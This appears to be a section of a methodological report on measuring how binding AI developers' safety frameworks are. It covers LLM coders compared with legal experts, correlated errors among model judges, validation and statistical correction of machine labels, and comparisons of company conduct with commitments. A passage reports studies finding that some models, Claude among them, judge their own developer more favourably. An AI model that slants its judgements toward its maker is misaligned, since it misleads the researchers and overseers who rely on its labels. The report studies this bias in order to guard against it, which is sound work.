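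Agreement between the runs and Zhu's codes also rose after the re-examination. This isn't independent evidence of accuracy, because Zhu chose to re-examine the items where the runs and the codes differed, and changed many of the codes to match the runs. A better test would apply the clarified rules to framework revisions that nobody had used in writing those rules, as Tai and Li recommend.

Zhu calls the lack of a second human coder the study's most consequential limitation. Every reliability check used a language model, and the one person who settled the disputes had also written the codebook and formed the hypothesis. Zhu points out that the first adjudication mostly moved codes away from "silent", which worked against the expected finding. The two other Claude models also gave similar strict rates on the sample, 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's codes. Zhu has released the documents,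 quotations, codes and instructions, so critics can dispute individual items or add a second human coding.

### Comparing models with legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a related task, judging whether an AI system complies with the EU AI Act. Companies rarely publish the technical documents needed for this judgement, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems for purposes such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. They steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward some violation. Three legal experts from a team of six lawyers, law graduates and law students rated each excerpt from 1 (very probably breaks the relevant article) to 5 (very probably complies).

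The experts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.65. It would have been 0.79 without two raters, one consistently harsh and one consistently generous. Ten models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model's ratings with the experts' median scores. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact match | Higher than experts | Lower than experts |
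|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.86 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| **GPT-5** | 0.85 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| **Grok 4** | 0.83 | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.78 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| **o3 mini** | 0.62 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

The kappa here is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors much more than small ones. On a five-point scale, an error of one point counts a sixteenth as much as an error of four. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore score 0.86 while matching the experts exactly on only 60% of the 120 excerpts. It was within one point of them on all but seven.

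Some models clearly scored the excerpts too high. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 2%. Telling a model to score more critically doesn't necessarily solve this. When the researchers did so with GPT-4o, its average excess fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its kappa also fell, from 0.78 to 0.72. The instruction lowered its scores without making it better at telling good documents from bad ones. A model that scores too high would make every safety framework look stricter, and if the excess varied with a company's writing style, it would also change the ranking.

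The excerpts may also have been easier to code than real documents. Models planned the violations and wrote the excerpts around them, and each excerpt dealt with a single article. A coder of safety frameworks may have to find an exemption in another section or notice that a clause is missing. On the other hand, developers have since replaced all ten models with stronger ones.

*AIReg-Bench* has no published results for the leading models of late 2026, but a newer test covers related skills. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) asked systems concrete questions about the AI Act and scored, among other things, whether they cited the right provisions and held up when challenged. The best systems scored around 90% and the worst about 30 points lower, but even the weaker systems usually wrote professional-sounding answers. A fluent explanation beside a label is therefore poor evidence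 that the label is right.

### Errors that models share

Models that give a clause the same label may all have made the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct. In *AIReg-Bench*, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92 with each other but only 0.78 and 0.73 with the experts. Both scored 42.5% of the excerpts too generously. A researcher who used these two models to check each other would have missed this bias.

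Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel of models loses in this way. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two answers with 91% to 93% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three therefore provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). A panel that combined weaker open models with leading ones supplied more independent evidence, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of these three.

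Using a different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised scoring models and found that the two types tended to make errors in the same places. Zhu's checks are more prone to shared errors than a panel of models from several companies would be, because Claude models did all the coding, mostly in repeated runs of a single model.

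### Claude coding Anthropic's documents

Zhu's use of Claude models as coders also raises a conflict of interest, because Anthropic makes Claude and two of the eight revisions with an account are Anthropic's. Those two revisions contain 165 of the 392 material changes (42%). Zhu discloses which Claude models did the coding but doesn't discuss whether their coding might be biased in Anthropic's favour.

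There is some reason to worry that language models would favour their own developers when coding commitments. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed bad news about their own company more favourably. On a scale where 1 would mean total favouritism, the effect was 0.15 for xAI and 0.05 for Anthropic. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no such effect. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude models also leaned toward Anthropic on two other tests, while GPT models were neutral and Gemini models leaned against Google.

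Finke and Casper also used models to score the answers and found no favouritism among these judges. But the judges didn't know which company's model had written each answer, whereas a framework usually names its company throughout. Knowing the name could matter, because *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that when models were told they were a different company's model, they switched their preference to that company.

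Zhu's published counts make it possible to see how much depends on Anthropic's documents.

| | Anthropic only | All other developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict rate** | 62% | 66% |
| **Lenient rate** | 24% | 35% |
| **Weakening share of changes to existing commitments** | 88% | 67% |
| **Weakenings silent (strict)** | 62% | 79% |
| **Strengthenings silent (strict)** | 64% | 48% |

Anthropic's lower silent rates could be due to favouritism or to the length of its accounts, which run to about 4,700 and 14,300 words, while no other developer's exceeds 2,200. Favouritism would be unlikely to produce Anthropic's weakening share of 88%. The main findings hold without Anthropic's documents. Most material changes are still silent on the strict reading, most changes to existing commitments are still weakenings, and the gap in openness between weakenings and strengthenings is wider.

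Individual codes could still be too lenient. Anthropic's older policy promised that, in certain circumstances, "we will delete model weights". Version 3.0 dropped this promise, and Anthropic's announcement discussed moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments" without mentioning deletion. Zhu first coded the change as partly announced, then as announced after the re-examination. Zhu recoded nine changes this way, most of them in Anthropic's version 3.0. The rules permit this because the announcement described the group of changes and its direction, but a sceptical reader might want someone other than Claude to have prompted the re-examination.

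A study can avoid the conflict by not using models to code their own makers' documents. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) used Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini as coders, but never to code their own answers. For safety frameworks, GPT and Gemini models could code Anthropic's documents while Claude and Gemini models coded OpenAI's. Researchers could also put another company's name on an Anthropic clause and test whether Claude labels the clause differently.

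None of this would remove the errors that all the models share, so the study still needs a second human coder. Zhu's 50-item sample is ready for that person to code, although a larger sample would give a more precise answer. The sample should include items that nobody has disputed, because when the model and the researcher make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a second look. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, resolved the disagreements between two coders, then audited a sample of the cases on which they had agreed and corrected some of those as well.

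## Validating the measure and correcting its errors

A second human coder would show whether Zhu's codes depend on one person's reading. But to check whether a score captures how binding a commitment is, a researcher has to compare it with evidence other than more coding from the same instructions.

Political scientists faced this problem when they began using software to analyze collections too large to read. Quinn, Monroe and colleagues (2010), in *How to analyze political attention with minimal assumptions and costs*, built a topic model for legislative speech and applied it to about 118,000 speeches from the US Senate. The topics had no predefined meanings, so the researchers had to establish them afterwards. Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, welcomed how much cheaper such methods made the study of political texts, and told users to "validate, validate, validate".

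The rule applies to each new use of a method. Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner (2023) point out in *ValiTex* that researchers choose a text method because it has worked on similar problems or because nothing else can handle so much text, not because a theory of language implies that it must work. A classifier's success with climate reports is therefore weak evidence that it will work on safety frameworks.

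### Tests that a measure can fail

Content validity is the degree to which a measure covers the whole concept and nothing outside it. Before scoring any real company, a researcher can test it by taking a firm clause and weakening it in one respect at a time, such as by changing "will" to "may", deleting the named officer, replacing a 20% threshold with "meaningful uplift", or adding an exemption on another page. The score should fall each time, but it should not change if the researcher adds two pages of company history. A measure fails if its score stays the same when an exemption cancels the duty, however well it reproduces human labels on single sentences. The cheap talk index would probably fail when "will" is changed to "may".

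The next step is to compare the software's scores with other measures of the same concept, preferably ones that work differently. Agreement between them is called convergent validity. Two programs that both count firm verbs will agree even where those verbs are misleading, but lawyers who read the clauses without seeing the software's scores are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The researcher could also use Stelling and colleagues' expert scores, but only for criteria that concern wording.

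Testing the measure on individual clauses is more reliable than testing it on whole frameworks, because there are more clauses to compare. Suppose the lawyers judge which clause is stricter in each of 200 pairs. If the software agrees with them on 180 pairs, the measure has passed. If it agrees on only 110, nobody should use it, since guessing would match about 100. If the result is in between, someone needs to read the disputed pairs, because the lawyers may have missed an exemption that the software detected.

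A measure should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it is unrelated to things it isn't meant to measure. Carvão and colleagues' scores looked weak on this when Colorado's AI Act scored higher than the Sherman Act on antitrust. For a measure of binding wording, the likely confounders are length, legal style, publication date and the company's reputation. If the scores follow the frameworks' word counts more closely than they follow the lawyers' judgements, they measure length.

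A sharper test is to score two unusual documents. An office-cleaning contract is full of duties, deadlines and penalties, so it should score high on binding wording and zero on AI safety. A long essay about AI catastrophe that promises nothing should score zero on binding wording and high on AI safety. If the software gives both documents middling scores on both scales, it is probably measuring formality or subject matter.

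A measure has predictive validity if its results match events outside it. In an early study of senators' press releases, Justin Grimmer found that senators wrote more often about the issues handled by committees they chaired. This pattern was already known, so finding it was a good check on the method. A measure of binding wording can be checked against revisions whose direction is already known. The score should drop where Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and it should usually drop on the commitments that Zhu coded as weakened and rise on those coded as strengthened. If it drops on only half of the weakened commitments, the measure is useless for comparing versions.

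Developers' conduct provides a different kind of check on the score, as emissions do for climate promises. If developers with firm wording skipped the tests they had promised as often as other developers did, the score would be invalid as a measure of substantive commitment, though it could still be a valid measure of binding wording.

### What researchers report in practice

Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, reviewed how political scientists validate topic models now that their use is routine. They found 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen of the articles listed the words most associated with some topics, and 11 of those offered no other validation. Four articles reported statistics on how well the model fitted the text. Five tested the meaning of topics with a method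 designed for their own study, such as comparing the topics with outside events. Only one article did all three.

Their count leaves out checks that researchers made but didn't report, and some of the articles used topic models only to explore a collection. But readers can judge only what a study reports, and a word list is little evidence of what a topic measures. One topic in Ying and colleagues' own data, Facebook posts by US senators, had these top ten words: health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare. They note that a reader couldn't easily tell whether to call it "healthcare" or "reproductive rights". The label matters because finding that female legislators talk more about healthcare has quite different implications from finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

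Ying and colleagues developed tests for paid online workers. They adapted Chang's word-intrusion test by having people compare small sets of words instead of single words. For example, a person sees four sets of four words, with three sets from one topic and one from another, and picks the odd set out. If the topic is coherent, most people pick correctly.

Other tasks test the researcher's topic labels. A person reads a document and four labels. In one version, three labels describe prominent topics in the document and the person picks the one that doesn't fit. In another, the person picks the only label that describes the document's main topic. Someone who guessed would get about 25 of 100 tasks right and seldom more than 34, so a modest number of tasks can reveal labels that mean nothing to other readers.

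The label tests need an adjustment before they can help with safety frameworks. The wrong answers in these tests are labels from the model's other topics, so a person choosing among "commitment to halt deployment", "cybersecurity", "staff training" and "incident reporting" will pick the first for any passage about halting, even one that promises nothing. Adding "discussion of whether to halt deployment" to the choices would test whether the label overstates what the passage promises. Paid non-experts may miss a legal exemption, so this version would need more qualified readers.

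Bernhard-Harrer, Ashour and colleagues (2025) reviewed a much larger set of 789 topic-model studies published between 2004 and early 2022. They found 445 nominally different validation methods, which they reduced to 32 by merging duplicates and dropping rare methods, then sorted into eight groups. The average study used methods from about three groups. Most studies (61%) compared several models, and 54% inspected the model's own output. Only 22% interpreted the topics against outside information such as events or theory.

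Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues found no sign that researchers were converging on a standard combination of validation methods. Actual practice is probably worse than they report, because they searched only for studies containing some form of the word "valid". They argue that a universal standard may be impossible, since a topic model has no single correct answer and its value depends on its purpose. That argument is reasonable for exploring a collection of texts but weak for a study of commitments, where qualified readers can usually say whether a clause requires an action or only permits it.

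Other text methods have a similar problem. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier and colleagues found that researchers stated what kind of evidence a validation step provided for only 9% of the steps they reported. To address this, they developed ValiTex, which has three stages. Researchers first gather substantive evidence, before measuring anything, by defining the concept, describing how it should appear in text, and justifying their choice of documents, method and unit of analysis. They then examine the model and its output for structural evidence, and compare the results with independent information for external evidence. ValiTex has separate checklists for seven uses, from word lists and scaling to language models. Researchers should explain why they skip any recommended step.

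ValiTex has no checklist for closed commercial models such as ChatGPT, because Birkenmaier and colleagues avoid using them for measurement. The provider can change the model without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the result. Excluding these models would rule out much current work, including Zhu's, which relied on Claude. Saving every answer lets others check the labels, but it doesn't let them run the same model on next year's frameworks. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

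### How labelling errors become false findings

Even if a model labels nine in ten commitments correctly, its errors could change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such errors. They gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with existing labels, mostly from human coders. One task was to decide whether sentences in British party manifestos lean left or right on the economy. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts with at least five prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

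The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the original labels and again with each set of machine labels. They counted a machine-based conclusion as wrong if it showed a significant difference where the original labels showed none, missed a difference the original labels showed, or reversed its direction.

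The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of cases where none existed, and it missed 32% of real differences and reversed the direction of another 4%. Its risk was therefore (26 + 32 + 4) ÷ 2, or 31%, which was the best result. The smallest models had a risk of 50%, barely better than the 53% that random labels gave.

Higher accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't eliminate it. When the task was picking out relevant tweets, the researchers found a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion even with an F1 score of 96%. Errors do the most harm when they differ between the groups being compared, and an overall F1 score doesn't show whether they do. Conclusions were wrong most often when the result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.

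A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. The figure was still 70% when the choice was limited to the seven best models. A reader who sees only the final prompt can't tell whether the researcher chose it before or after seeing the results, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

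Part of the 31% comes from strict scoring. If the original labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the machine labels give 0.051, the conclusion from the machine labels counts as wrong, although the two results are practically the same. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, and larger models did better throughout the study. But the gains were shrinking. In one family of models, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters cut the risk only from 37% to 32%. The tasks were easier than real coding in one respect, because the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, and in a safety framework the disputed clauses are often the ones that matter.

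Using human labels alone protected best against false differences. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, their rate was around 10%, compared with 30–40% when the researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. But small samples miss real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk was about 20%.

### Correcting a percentage

Many studies of commitments measure what share of a company's commitments are vague, or how that share changes over time, so they don't require the right label on every item. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2023), in *An improved method of automated nonparametric content analysis for social science*, note that quantitative social scientists usually care about such percentages rather than particular texts. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in a percentage, but most programs make one kind of error more often than the other, which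 biases the percentage.

Suppose 30 of 100 commitments are vague and a program has a recall of 0.9, so it flags 27 of them. Its specificity in the statistical sense, meaning the share of non-vague commitments it correctly leaves unflagged, is 0.8, so it also flags 14 of the other 70. The study would then report that 41% of commitments are vague, rather than the true 30%. The program's F1 score would be about 0.76, much like ClimateBERT's on climate promises.

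In general,

reported share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected figure is (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 0.21 ÷ 0.70, which recovers the true 30%. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) cites a correction of this sort from a 1970 paper on screening patients for bacteria in the urine.

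The correction works only if the error rates it uses match the program's error rates on the texts being measured. Suppose two companies, A and B, each word 30% of their commitments vaguely. The program has the same recall for both, but company B's lawyers add phrases such as "where applicable" to otherwise precise promises, which the program often misclassifies as vague.

| | Company A | Company B |
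|---|---|---|
| **True share of vague commitments** | 30% | 30% |
| **Recall** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Specificity** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Share the program reports** | 34% | 48% |
| **Corrected with the average specificity (0.8)** | 20% | 40% |
| **Corrected with each company's own specificity** | 30% | 30% |

The uncorrected figures show a gap of 14 points where there is none. Correcting both companies with the average error rate widens the gap to 20 points. Only correcting each company with its own error rates removes it. In *Grounding the comparative turn in communications*, Lind, Schoonvelde and colleagues (2025) similarly require researchers who compare countries or languages to show that the measure relates to the concept in the same way in each. A program that works well on American frameworks might do worse on one translated from Korean.

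Each error rate has to be estimated from its own set of human labels, and small samples make the estimates uncertain. If people label 70 commitments that aren't vague and the program classifies 80% of them correctly, the margin of error on its specificity is about nine points either way. Around the values in this example, a five-point error in specificity moves the corrected share by about five points. If the program had flagged only 15% of commitments, the formula would have given an impossible corrected share of −7%. Such a result usually means that the error rates came from too few texts or from the wrong ones.

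### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to do more than report a percentage, such as run a regression to test whether vague commitments became rarer after SB 53 took effect. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression enough that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

Their solution, design-based supervised learning, combines machine labels for every item with human labels for a random sample:

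1. The machine labels every commitment.
2. The researcher draws a random sample for people to label. Every commitment must have a known chance of selection, and that chance can't be zero.
3. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the machine label and other facts, such as which company wrote the commitment. The researcher trains it in rotation, so that no item's prediction comes from a model that has already seen its human label.
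4. The researcher computes a corrected value for every commitment and uses these values in the average or regression.

The corrected value for commitment i is

Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ ÷ πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

Here ĝᵢ is the predicted label, Yᵢ is the human label, and πᵢ is the probability that the commitment is selected for human labelling. Rᵢ is 1 if the commitment was selected and 0 if it wasn't, so the second half of the formula is zero for commitments that nobody labelled by hand.

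Suppose people label a random 100 of 1,000 commitments, so π is 0.1. For simplicity, ĝ here is the machine's label, 1 for vague and 0 for not vague. If the machine labels a commitment vague and the human coder disagrees, the corrected value is 1 + (1 ÷ 0.1) × (0 − 1), or −9. If the machine misses a vague commitment, the value is 10. Each error in the sample stands for about ten in the whole collection, so these values make sense only when added into a total. If the machine flags 410 of the 1,000 commitments as vague and makes 14 false alarms and 3 misses in the sample, the corrected total is 410 − 140 + 30, or 300, which gives the true share of 30%.

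That answer was exact only by chance, because of the sample drawn. Over many samples, the estimates would average to the right value, and Egami and colleagues prove that the method gives valid confidence intervals in large collections however biased the machine is. A more accurate machine only makes the intervals narrower. In this example, 100 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. Adding the raw machine labels reduces it to about 7.4, and predictions trained as in step 3 reduce it to about 6.5.

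The gains in Egami and colleagues' experiments were similarly modest. The table shows two of the tasks in which they estimated the share of texts in a category, using 100 human labels. Coverage is how often the 95% interval contained the true share, and typical error is the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the machine labels** | 78% | 57% |
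| **Bias with machine labels only** | 9.0 points | 34.8 points |
| **Coverage with machine labels only** | 0.6% | 0% |
| **Coverage with the combined method** | 96% | 95% |
| **Typical error with human labels only** | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| **Typical error with the combined method** | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement over machine labels alone comes from having a random sample labeled by humans. Once a study has that sample, machine labels add a little precision if they are fairly accurate and almost none if they aren't.

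Because the method requires a known chance of selection, researchers cannot take the common shortcut of reading only the commitments on which several models disagree. The other commitments would have no chance of selection, and no formula could then estimate the errors that the models share. A workable compromise is to read every disputed commitment and a random tenth of the rest, with π set to 1 and 0.1 respectively. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it will reproduce the flaws of a bad codebook.

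Baumann and colleagues tested this method and a related one. Both brought false differences down to the expected rate, but they increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. That is a serious drawback, although it mostly reflects how little researchers can establish from 100 labels. Analyses that use uncorrected machine labels find more differences because they overstate the certainty of the data.

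For safety frameworks, coding every commitment by hand is simpler than statistical correction. Zhu's study covered 710 commitments, which one person could code in about 59 hours at five minutes each. Two people working independently could produce a complete gold standard in a few weeks. Statistical correction is more useful for collections like the 14,584 annual reports in the cheap talk study, which are too many to code by hand.

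### What a dozen companies allow

If qualified people have coded every commitment in twelve frameworks, they can say that one company's framework is twice as vague as another's without any sampling error. Their only uncertainty is about the coding. If they treat the twelve as evidence of a general link between wording and conduct, they face sampling error as well.

Suppose the two correlate at 0.6 across the twelve developers, which would be a strong result in most social science. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be negligible or very strong. A single unusual company can also create or erase a correlation in a sample this small, which a researcher can check by recalculating the correlation with each company left out in turn.

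Studying revisions doesn't avoid the problem, because Zhu found only seven developers with more than one labelled version of their framework. If each was equally likely to tighten or loosen its wording overall, all seven would move in the same direction about 1.6% of the time, so seeing that would be decent evidence of a trend. At least six of the seven would do so 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Both figures assume the developers act independently, but they read each other's frameworks and are subject to some of the same laws.

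Testing many relationships makes false findings likely. Seven dimensions of wording and five indicators of conduct give 35 correlations, and one or two would probably be statistically significant at the 5% level even if wording had no connection with conduct. The researcher should choose the main comparison beforehand and label the others as exploratory.

Tests designed for samples still apply to the claim that firm wording makes developers more careful. That claim depends on what developers would have done with looser wording, which even data on every existing developer can't show. Some researchers would object that such tests don't apply because these twelve developers are close to the whole population. That objection is fair for descriptions of the frameworks.

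A sample of twelve companies can still settle some questions. One well-documented case of a developer ignoring a firm commitment refutes the claim that firm wording guarantees action. A correlation among twelve scores would be weaker evidence that the text affects conduct than several cases in which developers changed their conduct soon after changing the text and internal records explain why.

### Judging a published study

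A reader can check most of the following points from the paper and its appendix.

- **Claim:** Does the study say it measures wording, or does it call the same score "commitment" or "sincerity"?
- **Unit:** What counts as one commitment, and does the study give counts as well as percentages?
- **Gold standard:** Did at least two qualified people label the texts independently, and how well did they agree on each label before discussing it?
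- **Test sample:** Did the researchers draw it at random from the documents they studied, and keep it apart from the texts they used to write the codebook?
- **Group errors:** Are recall and specificity given separately for each company, period or language being compared?
- **Correction:** Do the main results allow for labelling errors, or does the study report an F1 score and then treat the machine's labels as true?
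- **Rival explanations:** Could length, legal style or the company's name produce the same ranking?
- **Choices:** How many models and prompts did the researchers try, and do the conclusions hold across all of them?
- **Sample size:** Do the margins of error depend on the number of organisations or on the much larger number of sentences?

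## Checking company commitments against company conduct

A study could pass every item on this list and still measure only wording. To find out whether companies keep their commitments, a researcher also needs to measure their conduct, using sources other than the documents that contain the commitments. If the researcher uses the same framework to score both the firmness of the commitments and the company's conduct, the two scores will agree however the company behaves.

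### Where evidence of conduct comes from

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| **System cards and released test results** | which tests the company says it ran, and the results it reports | whether it left out bad results, or whether the model recognised that it was being tested |
| **Dated actions** | whether a report, release or safeguard appeared on time and in the promised order | whether the action worked, or would have happened anyway |
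| **Outside tests and audits** | whether someone else gets the same result, or finds that staff followed the procedure | anything beyond the access that the company allowed |
| **Regulators' findings** | a breach, after an investigation with legal powers | compliance by companies that nobody investigated |
| **News reports, lawsuits and whistleblowers** | conduct that the company preferred to keep private | how common the conduct is, or whether an untested allegation is true |

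Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their abilities, test results and safeguards. These cards are the most detailed source of information on most companies, but the companies write them themselves.

Commitments with deadlines are easier to check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can see whether one has appeared. But researchers have to judge the company's conduct against the version in force at the time. Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and was on version 3.3 by 26 May, so an omission in April might breach one version but not the next.

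Outside audits are still rare and often narrow. Williams and Freund describe a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but outsiders have to review a Risk Report only in special cases. When Anthropic announced the policy, it wrote that its models did not yet require such a review, although it was running pilots. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers.

To turn this evidence into a measure, a researcher could list the commitments in force on a given date, with the trigger or deadline for each. People who haven't seen the wording scores would then look outside the framework for evidence of whether the company kept each commitment. They need more labels than "kept" and "broken", because a company can also keep a commitment late or withdraw it before it is tested. Some triggers will never have occurred, and outsiders often can't tell what the company did.

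How a researcher counts those unknown cases can decide the result. Suppose a framework contains 20 commitments, three of which have not been triggered. Of the other 17, the company has demonstrably kept eight and broken two, which leaves seven unknown. The share it kept is 47% (8/17) if unknowns count as broken, 88% (15/17) if they count as kept, and 80% (8/10) if the researcher leaves them out. Reporting only one of these figures would hide how many outcomes are unknown.

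### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with wording taken directly from the text. For instance, the commitment on societal risks became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

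Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, news reports and outside analyses. They read each company's main documents, used an AI search tool to find more, and checked the links it returned. When an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this level of agreement substantial, but it looks weaker after correcting for chance. Slightly more than half of the final scores were "yes". If the initial scores had a similar split, Krippendorff's alpha, which makes this correction, would be about 0.51, well below the usual minimum of 0.67. The researchers blame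 much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording in the commitments.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53%. The paper gives Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its averages are correct only if Adobe scored 50%, so the table uses 50%.

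Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, 34% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and 17% on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on weight security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of its three indicators. (The body of the paper gives the average for weight security as 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores match the 17% in its abstract.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company received credit for helping citizens understand the technology.

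The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped some of them earn a point for sharing information about risks, but one point in 30 explains little of that gap. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September group, 69% to 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the July group's business practices already suited the commitments. If so, some of the conduct they measured would have happened without any promise. For example, every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market them.

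### Silence, claims and free points

A "no" in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they were doing. A company that secured its model weights but published nothing about it would have received a zero, the same score as a company that left its weights unsecured.

Companies can also defend silence more easily on weight security than on any other subject, because details could help a thief. The average of 17% could therefore reflect secrecy as much as neglect. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, and argue that the others could probably disclose more without much risk. That is a good argument for more disclosure, but it isn't evidence of how well the silent companies protect their weights.

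Companies can also get too much credit. OpenAI and Microsoft received credit for stating that they had secure research environments and controlled access to them, though the researchers could not inspect the environments or the controls. Wang and colleagues did reject some companies' claims. For instance, they rejected Salesforce's claim about its bug bounty programme because the company had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

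The researchers were more generous where a commitment was vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers' rule was to credit a constructive step even if the company also did something that worked against it. A stricter rule would have fit the promise to "protect children" equally well. When wording is this loose, the conduct score depends partly on the scorer, which could create a false link between firm wording and good conduct or hide a real one.

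Some points required no action. Eight companies that made no audio or image models received all four points for marking such content. Those points are worth 13% of the total, so a company that made only text models could have matched Apple's overall score with them alone.

The study is a good measure of how much of the companies' compliance the public could verify at the end of 2024, but it doesn't establish that they kept 53% of their promises.

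### Do companies with better frameworks behave better?

All 16 companies signed essentially the same White House commitments, yet their conduct scores differed by as much as 70 points. A program would have scored the wording identically for every company, so even perfect text analysis could not have predicted which company would do well.

Safety frameworks do differ between companies, and eight of the 16 also appear in Stelling and colleagues' expert ranking of frameworks.

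| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety framework, scored in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% |
| **Google** | 77% | 20% |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% |
| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% |
| **Nvidia** | 50% | 16% |
| **Cohere** | 43% | 8% |

The rank correlation is high, at about 0.86, but with eight companies the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.97. The correlation also depends heavily on Nvidia and Cohere, which came last on both lists. Without them it falls to 0.66, which can't be distinguished from chance with only six companies.

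Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence of company conduct in December 2024, while Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks in force in 2025, including an Anthropic policy from May of that year. Wording adopted after December 2024 can't have caused the conduct that Wang and colleagues recorded. The two studies also cover different subjects, because the White House commitments include watermarks, children's safety and climate research, which safety frameworks seldom address.

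The two measures are also not independent. Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks as possible evidence, and a company with a large policy staff can produce both a detailed framework and plenty of material about its good conduct. The correlation could arise because frameworks with firm commitments lead to careful conduct, or because some companies are better at documentation.

### Company safety indices

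The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published a newer comparison in July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

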